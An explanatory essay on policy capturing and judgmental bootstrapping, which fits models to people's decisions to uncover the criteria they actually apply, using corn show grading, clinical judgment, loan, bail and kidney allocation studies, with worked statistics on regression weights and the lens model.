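# Using models of human decisions to find the criteria people actually apply

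## Criteria stated, applied and endorsed

People who lend money, hire staff, diagnose patients or sentence offenders often cannot fully state the criteria they use. One way to find these criteria is to record many of a person's decisions, fit a statistical model that predicts them from the facts of each case, and inspect the model for criteria the person never mentioned. Psychologists call this policy capturing or judgment analysis, and forecasters call it judgmental bootstrapping. The method is about a century old, and researchers have most recently applied it to records of which of two AI-written answers people prefer.

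One of the earliest applications was to corn. Between about 1890 and 1910, farmers in the American Midwest took their best ears to corn shows, where judges ranked them using a printed scorecard. The original aim was to reward the corn likely to yield most. *Corn and Corn-Growing* (Wallace and Bressman, 1923) describes the ear judges wanted as ten inches long and seven and a half inches around, with eighteen to twenty-two straight rows of tightly packed kernels. *Selecting and Judging Corn* (Hutchison, 1910) gave Missouri farmers nearly the same measurements. The reasoning was sensible enough, since a big ear with little cob ought to hold more grain.

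In 1917 Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn and fitted an equation to the ratings of a typical expert. Armstrong (2001) recounts in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* that the equation tracked the experts' ratings closely but was only weakly related to the corn's actual yield. The equation also showed that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. In 1923 Henry A. Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, drew on this work to argue that researchers could study mental work much as Frederick Taylor had studied manual labour.

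Field trials also supported this. For ten years the Ohio experiment station bred one strain for long ears and another for short ones, and Wallace and Bressman report that ears of six or seven inches yielded almost exactly as much as ears of nine or ten. In *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, Love and Wentz (1917) found that average circumference was the only feature of the seed ear significantly related to yield. On rich bottom land in Indiana, however, the rough, many-rowed type that many graders liked did seem to yield more.

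### Three lists

The corn shows involved three lists of criteria that only partly overlapped. The stated criteria were those on the scorecard. The applied criteria were whatever the graders' rankings depended on. The endorsed criteria were those a grader would accept as good reasons after thinking them over.

Stated and applied criteria diverged around 1900, when graders began to prefer corn with a rough dent, meaning a rough surface at the crown of the kernel. Wallace and Bressman give a plausible explanation. Hundreds of samples reached the shows, most of them about equally good by the original scorecard, so graders needed another way to separate them and "unconsciously" thought more and more about such "fancy points". This is the account of two informed observers, not a measurement, but exhibitors evidently believed something like it. A farmer could learn the graders' tastes by attending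 shows and talking to them, then search 50,000 or 100,000 ears for a matching sample.

Perry Holden, the Iowa State scientist who did most to promote the state's corn shows, illustrates the gap between stated and endorsed criteria. In a 1910 article reprinted in *Contributions of Corn Yield Tests*, Holden wrote that the best ear is the one that will give the greatest profit when planted. His scorecard was supposed to identify such ears. According to Marcus, in *Comment*, a series of county trials after 1906 called into question whether it did, and Holden withdrew some of his stated criteria, revising the card to concentrate on the kernels in the middle of the ear and ignore those at the butt and tip.

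Holden also blamed the graders. They had often strayed from his guidelines, he said, and so had picked inferior corn. If he was right, the graders were applying criteria that he, at least, did not endorse. (His own guidelines had not done well in the trials either, so the complaint deserves some suspicion.)

Endorsement depends on what the decision is for. Wallace and Bressman, who cared about yield, printed their own scorecard, which called for ears only seven inches long and gave length 5 points out of 100. But they also remarked that picking show corn appeals to farmers "with an eye for the beautiful". A grader who thought of the show as a beauty contest could read every yield trial and still endorse long, straight-rowed ears, because the trials show only that length is a poor guide to yield, not that a grader is wrong to want it.

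### Unstated, unstatable and disowned

A tacit criterion is a feature that a person's decisions depend on but that the person has not stated. It may be unstated for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

Some criteria are merely unstated, often because they seem too obvious to list. Wallace and Bressman's yield scorecard has no line for whether the seed will grow because, as a note underneath explains, this is assumed on every such card. Asking people is enough to reveal a criterion like that.

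Other criteria are difficult or impossible to state. Holden's scorecard included "cheerfulness", a quality graders thought they could see, but the word didn't help anyone else recognize it. Hegdé and Bart (2018) studied this problem under controlled conditions in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*. They trained volunteers to sort unfamiliar computer-generated shapes into two categories using only labelled examples, then had them explain each decision in writing. Newcomers who read the explanations sorted the shapes only modestly better. Explanations that pointed to one particular part of the object helped much more than those about its overall form, and neither group could reliably tell which explanations would help. The study had only 13 participants and used artificial shapes, and poor writing may account for some of the result. Still, people can clearly learn to make a distinction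 without learning to describe it.

A disowned criterion is one that a person rejects as a reason when it comes up. Armstrong's example is an interviewer who believes she is judging job skills, while the candidate's weight, height, looks or accent also affects her verdict. Asking her, however patiently, is unlikely to reveal this because introspection is limited. When told of the finding, she may deny that accent matters to her, or accept that it does and wish that it didn't.

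### What it means to apply a criterion

"The graders went by length" could mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest reading is that length helps predict the rating. Records of past decisions are enough to establish this, provided the model also predicts ratings for ears that weren't used to build it. But long ears also tend to be heavy, so length would predict the ratings even if a grader responded only to weight.

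On the causal reading, a change in length alone would change the rating. Supporting this claim requires an experiment or a comparison close to one. A researcher can't change the length of an ear of corn, but can look for pairs of ears that differ only in length. Paper files are easier to vary, because a researcher can send a loan officer two applications that differ in a single entry. But an application from a 19-year-old with twenty years in the same job will make the officer suspect an error, and the researcher will learn little about how age counts in ordinary cases. Armstrong therefore advises that invented cases should seem realistic to the expert.

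The most demanding reading is that the grader has a rule about length in mind and follows it. Decisions alone seldom show whether this is so, since quite different rules can produce the same rankings. Better evidence comes from what a person looks up and in what order, what they say while deciding, and how they decide cases where the suspected rule gives odd results. For example, a grader who requires ears to be at least ten inches long should rate ears of 9.9 and 10.1 inches very differently, while one who generally likes long ears should rate them about the same.

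The rules people hold can differ from the criteria that show up in their decisions. An accent can sway an interviewer who has no rule about accents. A grader can hold a firm rule against crooked rows that leaves no trace in the data, because nobody brings a crooked ear to a show. This would be a hazard in modelling the corn shows. Where most of the samples already satisfied the original scorecard, a model fitted to the final rankings would give great weight to the fancy points and almost none to the qualities that had got the corn into the show.

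If a tacit criterion is defined as something that decisions depend on, it must help cause those decisions. Showing that it predicts them is not enough to establish this, but there is no need to show that people mentally represent it as a rule.

### The procedure in five steps

Dhami and Ayton's 2001 study of British bail decisions shows how this kind of research usually proceeds. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) use it as their example in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*.

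1. Collect cases. The researchers drew nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community, from legal guidelines, training, interviews, earlier literature and observation of hearings. They then wrote 41 hypothetical cases in which the cues varied.
2. Record decisions. Each of 81 judges chose between unconditional bail, bail with conditions, and custody for every case. Only afterwards did they rank the cues by importance, which gave the researchers a stated list to compare with the applied one.
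3. Fit a model, one for each decision-maker. The traditional choice is a regression equation, which adds up the cues after multiplying each by a weight.
4. Inspect the model to see which cues carry weight, how much, and in which direction, and set the result beside what the person said.
5. Test what the model shows. The bail study kept back seven cases for checking predictions. A claim about a particular criterion calls for more, ideally new cases in which only that feature changes.

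The first step matters because a model can give weight only to what someone has recorded. Armstrong recommends including cues that might matter even if the expert never names them. He suggests using at least 20 cases if they are invented and more than 100 if they are real, since cues in real cases tend to rise and fall together. He also advises discarding any cue whose weight contradicts the expert's beliefs, which suits forecasting better than the search for tacit criteria. In a small sample such a weight is often a fluke, but a disowned criterion would look the same, so a researcher looking for one should collect more cases before discarding the cue.

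### Reading the numbers

A regression weight is the amount by which the model's prediction changes when one cue rises by one unit and the other cues stay the same. If a model of a corn grader's ratings gives length a weight of 4 points per inch, two ears that differ by two inches in length but match on the other cues will have predicted ratings 8 points apart. The size of the weight depends on the unit (4 points per inch is about 1.6 per centimetre), so researchers usually put the cues on a common scale before comparing their weights.

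Held-out data are cases that the researcher leaves out when fitting a model and uses only to check it. The check is needed because a model can fit its own data closely and still predict new cases poorly. For example, an equation with nine weights and a constant has ten adjustable numbers, so it can generally reproduce any ten decisions perfectly, including ten coin tosses. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes a milder form of the problem, in which early psychometricians found that weights calculated on one sample gave a lower correlation when applied to a second.

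The psychologist Kenneth Hammond reported a check of this kind in 1955. Clinicians had estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond modeled each clinician's estimates for 39 of the patients and used the model to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and estimate was 0.85.

Squaring that correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in a person's decisions that the model accounts for. Here it is about 72 percent. The remaining 28 percent could come from criteria missing from the model, from a way of combining cues that the equation cannot express, or from noise.

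A common measure for yes-or-no decisions is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen case that got a yes higher than a randomly chosen case that got a no. If a loan officer approved three applications and refused two, there are six pairs of one approved and one refused application. A model that scores the approved application higher in five of those pairs has an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1.

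Noise is variation in decisions that does not come from the case, as when someone answers the same file differently on different days. It limits how accurately any model can predict them. Suppose an officer sees 100 files twice and reverses the decision on 20 of them. A model that reads only the file must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong at least once on each of those 20 and can match at most 180 of the 200 decisions. A model that matches 150 may be missing something, while one that matches 178 has very little room to improve. For this reason the bail study included seven duplicate cases. Dhami and Mumpower report that in research of this kind the correlation between a person's first and second answers is generally only moderate.

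### Modelling the decision and modelling the outcome

The same cues can be used to predict people's judgments or the outcomes they are judging. Hughes's equation predicted how experts would judge an ear of corn, whereas an equation for yield would predict how much corn would grow from it. Similarly, a bank needs a model of defaults to reduce them and a model of approvals to learn what its loan officers reward. An AUC of 0.9 for the approvals model would mean that the officers are predictable, but they could still be wrong most of the time.

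Comparing a model of people's judgments with a model of the actual outcomes is more informative than using either alone. Armstrong describes a 1984 study by Werner and colleagues in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 mental patients would become violent. The psychiatrists predicted more violence from patients who seemed suspicious, with a correlation of 0.49, but the correlation between suspiciousness and actual assaults was close to zero (−0.03). Previous assaults and hostility were related to the assaults that patients committed in the week after admission. A model of the psychiatrists' predictions reveals that they associated suspiciousness with danger, but a model of the assaults is needed to show that the association was worthless.

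In the corn study, Hughes reported how poorly the equation predicted yield, but not how well the experts' own ratings did. The experts could have seen something in an ear that the equation missed. The results of Love and Wentz make that unlikely, since little in the appearance of a seed ear helped to predict yield.

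## Fitting an equation to one person's judgments

Psychologists usually compare models of judgments with models of outcomes using the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in work on visual perception. The cues sit like a lens between an outcome, such as whether a patient becomes violent, and a person's judgment of it. Each cue has one weight in an equation for the outcome and another in an equation for the judgment. The more closely the two equations' predictions agree, the more accurate the person can be. In Werner's study of psychiatrists, patients' suspiciousness was strongly related to the judgment but hardly at all to the outcome.

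*"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) dates judgment analysis from 1955, when Kenneth Hammond used the lens model to study clinical psychologists. But *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) notes that in 1923 Henry A. Wallace had suggested using the same kind of equation to analyse corn graders' ratings. Hammond added the theory that clinical judgment is like vision, in that both require inferring something hidden from several signs, none of them fully reliable.

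### What goes into a study

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, sets out what the researcher has to control. Every case must come with the same list of cues, each cue must be a number or a category, and its values must run in order from less to more. A checklist of symptoms or a profile of test scores qualifies. A conversation with the patient does not, because the clinician may respond to something that nobody wrote down. Hoffman conceded that such information might matter, but saw no way to measure its effect. ("Paramorphic", a word borrowed from mineralogy, marks a limit of the method: the equation may reproduce judgments without describing the thinking behind them.)

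The lists of attributes can be long. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which 40 accounting students each rated 160 invented job offers with 19 attributes, and a 1976 study in which 16 insurance managers judged 200 profiles with 66 attributes. Predictions from the managers' equations had correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 with their judgments on cases not used to fit the equations.

The insurance study used 66 cues but only 200 profiles. Dawes says a researcher may need 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. By that standard, the study needed about a thousand profiles.

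### The equation and its weights

Hoffman's linear model treats a judgment as a weighted sum:

$$J = b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_kX_k$$

Here $J$ is the judgment, the $X$s are the $k$ cues and the $b$s are their weights. The researcher chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors across all the cases. The multiple correlation, $R$, is the correlation between the equation's predictions and the person's judgments.

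How high $R$ can go depends on how noisy the person is. Hoffman reports on two people who judged the intelligence of 100 individuals from nine cues, then did it again several days later. The first person's two sets of judgments correlated at 0.876 and the second person's at 0.836. The equations correlated with their judgments at 0.948 and 0.829. (An equation can agree with people better than they agree with themselves, because both of their sets of answers contain noise and the equation's predictions contain none.)

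Dividing $R$ by the square root of the repeat correlation corrects for the noise. The result is slightly more than 1 for the first person, which sampling error can produce, and 0.907 for the second. A weighted sum therefore accounted for practically all the consistent variation in the first person's judgments. For the second, it left 17.7 percent of the consistent variation unexplained, which a different way of combining the cues might explain.

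Reading the weights is harder than checking the fit. Researchers often rescale the judgment and every cue to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and they call the weights in the rescaled equation betas. If the cues are uncorrelated, the squared betas add up to $R^2$, so each is that cue's share of the variance explained. When the cues overlap, as they do in most real files, the squares no longer add up. Hoffman proposed a relative weight instead:

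$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i r_i}{R^2}$$

In this formula, $\beta_i$ is the cue's beta and $r_i$ is its simple correlation with the judgment. The products $\beta_i r_i$ sum to $R^2$, so the relative weights sum to 1. This made them easy to compare with the weights people said they used.

### How a cue can matter and still get a zero

Hoffman's case for relative weights rests partly on a textbook example. One cue correlates 0.400 with the judgment, a second correlates 0 with it, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. The betas are:

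$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_1 - r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2} = \frac{0.400}{0.500} = 0.800$$

$$\beta_2 = \frac{r_2 - r_1r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2} = \frac{-0.283}{0.500} = -0.566$$

The second cue does not predict the judgment on its own, yet it gets a large negative weight. Statisticians call such a cue a suppressor. Subtracting it removes a part of the first cue that is unrelated to the judgment, which improves the prediction.

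The relative weights look simpler. Here $R^2$ is 0.800 × 0.400 + (−0.566) × 0, or 0.320, so the first cue's relative weight is 0.320/0.320 = 1 and the second cue's is 0. Hoffman thought these weights were right, because the second cue's beta would be −0.566 even if the person had never seen that cue. A researcher could add variables the person never saw to the analysis afterwards and find sizeable betas for some of them.

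But a person who sees the second cue and subtracts it can also produce judgments that have zero correlation with it. For example, a loan officer might like high incomes and dislike large debts, at a bank where applicants' incomes and debts have a correlation of 0.707. In standard units, the officer's rating is 0.800 times income minus 0.566 times debt, plus some noise. The correlation between rating and debt is then 0.800 × 0.707 − 0.566, which is zero because the penalty for debt cancels the credit that indebted applicants get for their higher incomes.

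All three correlations match Hoffman's example, so the relative weight of debt is zero here too. Yet the rating would fall if an applicant's debts rose while their income stayed the same. Debt is therefore one of this officer's criteria on the causal reading of "applying a criterion", but the relative weight doesn't show this.

Hoffman's worry about unseen cues is also less serious than it looks. If the officer responded only to income and never saw the debts, the ratings would still correlate with debt, because income does. That correlation would be 0.400 × 0.707, or 0.283, and the formula above would give debt a beta of zero. A beta of −0.566 for someone who ignores debt would usually mean that the researcher had left out something else in the file, such as a line giving income after repayments. If the researcher has listed everything the person saw, as Hoffman recommends, a large negative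 beta is good evidence that the person counts the cue against the applicant.

Relative weights can also be negative. If the second cue's correlation with the judgment were 0.100 instead of 0, the two relative weights would be about 1.16 and −0.16, and a share of minus 16 percent has no clear meaning.

*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) argues for a plainer measure, the raw weight in the cue's own units. For the loan officer, this would be the number of rating points lost for each extra thousand dollars of debt. The researchers modelled 14 people's judgments under three patterns of correlation among the cues. The raw weights did not change significantly across the patterns, but the simple correlations and the betas did.

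With only fourteen people, the test could have missed moderate shifts. But there is good reason to expect the result, because a beta is the raw weight multiplied by the spread of the cue and divided by the spread of the judgments. If a bank's applicants all earn about the same, income will have a low beta even if the officers care about it a lot.

Raw weights need a common scale before anyone can say that income matters more than debt. One option is to measure how much the rating changes when each cue goes from a fixed low value to a fixed high one, using the same two values for every officer.

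### When the model beats the person

Once there is an equation for the outcome as well, the two sides of the lens combine in a single formula. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, uses the version that Tucker published in 1964:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the person's accuracy, meaning the correlation between their judgments and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the multiple correlation between the cues and the outcomes. It measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome at best.
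- $R_s$ is the multiple correlation between the cues and the person's judgments.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations, one for outcomes and one for judgments.
- $C$ is the correlation between the errors of the two equations.

The formula follows from splitting the judgments and the outcomes each into a prediction and an error. Least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with every cue, and so with both predictions, which are weighted sums of the cues. Judgments and outcomes can therefore correlate only through their predictions, which gives the first term, and through their errors, which gives the second.

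Now put the captured policy in place of the person. Its output is a weighted sum of the cues, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second term disappears. The accuracy of the model is therefore $r_m = G R_e$, and its advantage over the person is:

$$r_m - r_a = G R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is the gain from removing everything in the judgments that the equation cannot predict, much of which is noise. The second is the loss from removing anything valid along with the noise, such as the use of an unlisted cue or a pattern that no weighted sum can express. The model predicts outcomes better than the person whenever the gain exceeds the loss. If $C$ is zero, anyone whose linear policy has some validity but who applies it inconsistently will do worse than their own model.

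Goldberg tested this on a task that psychologists thought unsuitable for weighted sums. Paul Meehl had collected the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire, and each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Clinicians traditionally believed that the pattern of the scores distinguished the two conditions. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate every profile from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings.

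The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 models did better than the clinicians they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the profiles and compared them with the clinicians on the other half, the models again did better in 86 percent of the comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles, they did better in 72 percent. But the models' advantage was small and varied from place to place. In one group of 181 patients, the typical clinician's correlation was 0.067 higher than the typical model's.

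Goldberg also created a composite clinician by averaging all 29 ratings of each profile. The composite was more accurate than the typical clinician or the typical model, at 0.35, but this time modelling did not help. The composite's model scored 0.33. The terms of the equation show why. ($R_e$ was 0.46 in both cases, and the gains and losses below follow from Goldberg's rounded figures.)

| | Typical clinician | Composite clinician |
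|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency, $1-R_s$ | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Agreement of predictions, $G$ | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Agreement of errors, $C$ | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Gain from modelling | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Loss from modelling | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Accuracy of clinician | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Averaging had already cancelled much of the noise, since one clinician's slip on one profile barely moves the mean of 29 ratings. An equation therefore had only about half as much left to gain by removing noise. Averaging also made clearer any valid pattern that many of the clinicians had noticed, which would explain the higher $C$. The equation discarded that pattern, and the loss now slightly outweighed the gain.

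### Beyond one group of clinicians

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the outcomes. The means were 0.81 for $G$, 0.79 for $R_e$, 0.80 for $R_s$ and 0.05 for $C$. The estimated accuracy of people's models, $GR_e$, averaged 0.64, so replacing people with their own equations would have raised the correlation by about 0.09. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

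Most of the tasks in the 2007 collection came from laboratories and often had only two or three cues, which were uncorrelated. The model's average advantage was 0.10 in the laboratory and 0.06 in field studies. Expertise made a larger difference, with an advantage of 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts.

The experts also had a much higher $C$, averaging 0.17 against 0.03 for novices. Experts and novices mostly worked on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, a positive $C$ means that the judgments contain something that helps predict the outcome but is missing from the equation. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people were using cues the researchers didn't know about, or were using the listed ones in a nonlinear way. The errors of a captured policy are therefore worth examining for tacit criteria, as well as its weights.

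Part of the error, however, arises only because the researcher chose the wrong scale. Dawes recounts a 1976 study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly and their models 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers did better than their own models. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and refitted the equations to the same judgments, 72 percent of the models beat the officers they were based on.

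### Almost any weights will do

In 1971, Dawes argued that a model of an expert's judgments predicts well because experts apply valid principles inconsistently, and the equation captures the principles without the inconsistency. If so, the experts' own weights should predict better than arbitrary ones. Dawes reported a test of this prediction in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) and withdrew the explanation.

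For each of several prediction tasks, Dawes and an assistant put the cues on a common scale and built 10,000 equations with random weights. They fixed only the sign of each weight in advance, so that a higher aptitude score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every cue equally. The table shows the average correlation with the outcome in the five tasks that Dawes summarized in 1979.

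| Task | People | Their models | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by 80 students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by 41 Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students, predicted by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
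| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Only in the ellipse experiment did the weights taken from people clearly beat random ones. Equal weights beat both every time. (They must beat the average random equation, because an equal-weight equation is in effect the average of all the random ones, and averaging cancels some of their errors.)

This happens because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to produce similar scores. For example, if two cues, $X$ and $Y$, are on a common scale, the equation $X + 2Y$ gives $Y$ twice the weight of $X$, and $2X + Y$ does the reverse. If the cues are uncorrelated, the scores from the two equations still correlate at 0.80. If the cues correlate at 0.5, the scores correlate at 0.93.

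Dawes concluded that linear models were very useful for making predictions but were "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit too easily. By 1979 he thought human skill lay in choosing the cues, coding them and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. He cites a 1972 study by Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the coded features did when a regression equation combined them.

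Dawes's table shows how well random weights predicted outcomes. To learn which criteria a person applies, we need to compare how well different weights predict that person's decisions, and the correlation between the cues greatly affects this comparison.

Suppose a loan officer gives income twice the weight of savings, and an equation with those weights correlates 0.90 with the officer's ratings. If income and savings are uncorrelated among the applicants, an equation with the weights reversed will correlate only 0.72 with the ratings, and the researcher can easily reject it. If income and savings correlate at 0.9, the reversed equation will reach 0.89, and a researcher with 100 ratings will usually be unable to tell whether the officer gives more weight to income or to savings.

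Adding cues makes the problem worse. *Fungible weights in multiple regression* (Waller, 2008) shows that with three or more cues, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same fit, at any level of fit below the best. UCLA's *How can I generate fungible regression weights* notes that this is true even for weights that explain only 0.005 less of the variance than the best set. How much these sets differ depends on the data. A researcher who publishes one set of fitted weights should therefore also report how much the weights could change before the predictions became noticeably worse.

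Invented cases help because the researcher can make the cues uncorrelated, but they are less realistic, and the effect can go beyond a few odd-looking files. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that Brunswik expected people to substitute one cue for another when cues overlap. An officer might go by income in one file and by occupation in the next, where the income figure looks unreliable. One fixed set of weights would then average several ways of judging, and might not describe any of them.

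An equation usually shows the direction of a cue's effect, and the combined importance of a group of overlapping cues, more reliably than the exact weights within the group. Ordinary bank files may give a researcher good grounds for saying that an officer favours applicants with money. But to say whether income or savings counts for more, the researcher needs the officer's ratings of high earners with no savings and low earners with large savings, and few such people may have applied.

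## A model can predict a decision without describing how it was made

Hoffman called his equations "paramorphic" by analogy with two minerals. Aragonite and calcite are both calcium carbonate, but their atoms are arranged differently, so they differ in hardness and in their effect on light. Aragonite can turn into calcite over time without changing its composition, and mineralogists call the resulting calcite a paramorph. Hoffman compared a fitted equation to a mineral's chemical formula. The equation accounts for some properties of a person's judgment and helps to predict others, but the judgment's underlying structure remains unknown.

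Hoffman argued that even perfect prediction would not show that a researcher had discovered the mental process, because different formulas can give the same answers. His example was a clinician who judges patients from two scores, $X$ and $Y$. These two equations predict the clinician's judgments equally well:

$$J = X + Y \qquad\qquad J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

The expression under the root is $(X+Y)^2$, so the results are identical and no judgment could reveal which formula the clinician was "using". (Strictly, this holds only if $X+Y$ is never negative. If both scores are −1, the first formula gives −2 and the second gives 2.)

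Hoffman thought a model only had to predict one set of events from another and suggest further tests, without resembling anything inside the person. For his purposes, he defined "mental process" as the relationship between the information and the judgment, so once a model captured that relationship, there was nothing more to discover about the process.

Whether predicting decisions is enough to identify tacit criteria depends on where the competing models give the same results. Hoffman's two formulas give the same results for every patient whose scores have a positive sum, so they also give the same result for what would happen if $X$ rose and $Y$ stayed the same. The causal reading of "applying a criterion" requires nothing more. The difficulty arises when models give the same results for all the recorded cases but differ on unrecorded ones.

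### Two rules, the same choices

Suppose a loan officer can lend to only one of two applicants, and the file gives three yes-or-no facts about each: whether they have a steady job, savings and a guarantor. One rule is to go through the facts in that order and choose by the first one on which the applicants differ. Another is to give 4 points for a job, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and choose the applicant with the higher total.

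The two rules always lead to the same choice, although the first uses little of the file and the second uses all of it. If only one applicant has a job, that applicant leads by 4 points, and the other can gain at most 2 + 1 = 3 from savings and a guarantor. If they are level on jobs and only one has savings, that applicant leads by 2 points, and the other can gain only 1 from a guarantor. The eight possible applicants form 28 pairs, and the rules agree on all of them. If the officer follows either rule without error, nobody can tell which one from a record of the choices, however long.

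The officer's choices don't determine the weights either. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 would produce the same decisions, as would 5, 3 and 1, so a researcher can't conclude from the equation's weights that this officer cares twice as much about jobs as about savings.

The choices do show that all three facts are criteria, that each counts in the applicant's favour, and that a job outranks savings and a guarantor together. Both rules imply this, so a researcher who wants to know only which criteria the officer applies loses little by not knowing which rule the officer uses. But if the bank starts to record savings in dollars, the two rules can lead to different decisions. An officer who adds up points might let a very large balance make up for the lack of a job, while one who stops at the first difference never would. Hoffman's reply is therefore good enough for cases where the models agree, but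 a bank that wants to use the model on new kinds of files needs to know more about how the officer decides.

Besides the choices themselves, a researcher could record:

- **What the officer looks up.** A researcher can hide each fact behind a button and record the clicks. An officer who uses the first rule should check both applicants' jobs and stop if they differ. One who adds up points should open everything. (Having to click may itself encourage people to look at less.)
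- **How long each choice takes.** Compare an applicant with only a job against one with savings and a guarantor, and then an applicant with only a guarantor against one with nothing. The totals differ by one point in both pairs, so an officer who adds should find them about equally hard. An officer who goes fact by fact should be quicker with the first pair, where the job settles the matter, than with the second, where it takes all three facts.

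A model built from a person's plausible explanation of their decisions can predict those decisions less accurately than a simpler model. Hoffman describes "Psychologist D", who rated people's sociability from eight scales of a personality questionnaire. In a long interview, D explained that he looked for an overall pattern. He gave little weight to scores near the average and considered some scales in pairs, one pair mattering only if both scores were very high or very low. Hoffman turned this account into an equation with products of scales and curves that gave extra weight to extreme scores. The equation's predictions correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary weighted sum of the eight scales.

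D's account may still have been true. Hoffman had to choose particular curves and products to represent D's words, and may have chosen badly. Weighted sums also tend to fit well however people make their decisions, as explained in the previous section. But the case shows that one model can predict a person's decisions better while another matches the person's own account more closely.

### Bail decisions in two London courts

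In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Mandeep Dhami compared a step-by-step rule with a weighted sum using real bail decisions. The earlier study by Dhami and Ayton had used hypothetical cases. The new data came from observations of hearings in two London courts and covered the defendant, the offence, and what the police, the prosecution and any previous court had done. Dhami grouped the outcomes into unconditional bail and "punitive" decisions, meaning custody or bail with conditions.

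In the simpler model, called the matching heuristic, the judge checks a few cues in a fixed order and makes a punitive decision as soon as one cue points towards it. If none does, the defendant gets unconditional bail. The rival model, Franklin's rule, is named after Benjamin Franklin's advice to list and weigh the considerations on each side. It gives every cue a weight, adds up the weighted cues and compares the total with a threshold. Dhami took it to represent how due process requires a judge to decide.

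The matching heuristic predicted the decisions better in both courts. It used the prosecution's request and the earlier decisions of the previous court and the police, so Dhami concluded that the judges were "passing the buck". Under English law, judges should consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community, but a model that left these out predicted their decisions better than one that included them.

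This is good evidence that the other authorities' decisions largely predict the judge's. It is weaker evidence about how judges think, because a weighted sum can make exactly the same predictions as the matching heuristic. The sum gives one point for each of the three cues that points towards a punitive decision, and predicts a punitive decision whenever the total is at least one. The order in which the judge supposedly checks the cues does not affect the predictions. Dhami's comparison is evidence against one particular weighted sum, which included every cue, but it does not show whether judges add up cues.

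A good fit is also not enough to show that judges pass the buck to police and prosecutors. Police and prosecutors also respond to the offence and the defendant's record, so their requests may predict the judge's decision partly because the judge weighed the same facts independently. A direct test would give judges pairs of files that differ only in what the prosecution asked for.

### Who should get the kidney

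Research on kidney transplants has studied this problem both by asking people how they decide and by fitting models to their choices. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public. The participants said which facts about patients should matter, then chose between two patients three times and explained their reasoning.

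Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Two suggested using age only to give lower priority to patients who were much older than the others. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years or so, often because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Several participants also ignored small differences between patients, even on features they considered important.

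A weighted sum that counts each dependent would misdescribe someone who cares only whether a person has any. But a researcher who knew this could keep the weighted sum and replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no cue. The four participants who changed their opinions during the interview are harder to accommodate, because an equation with fixed weights describes a person whose criteria don't change. Another six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said that more information might change their decisions.

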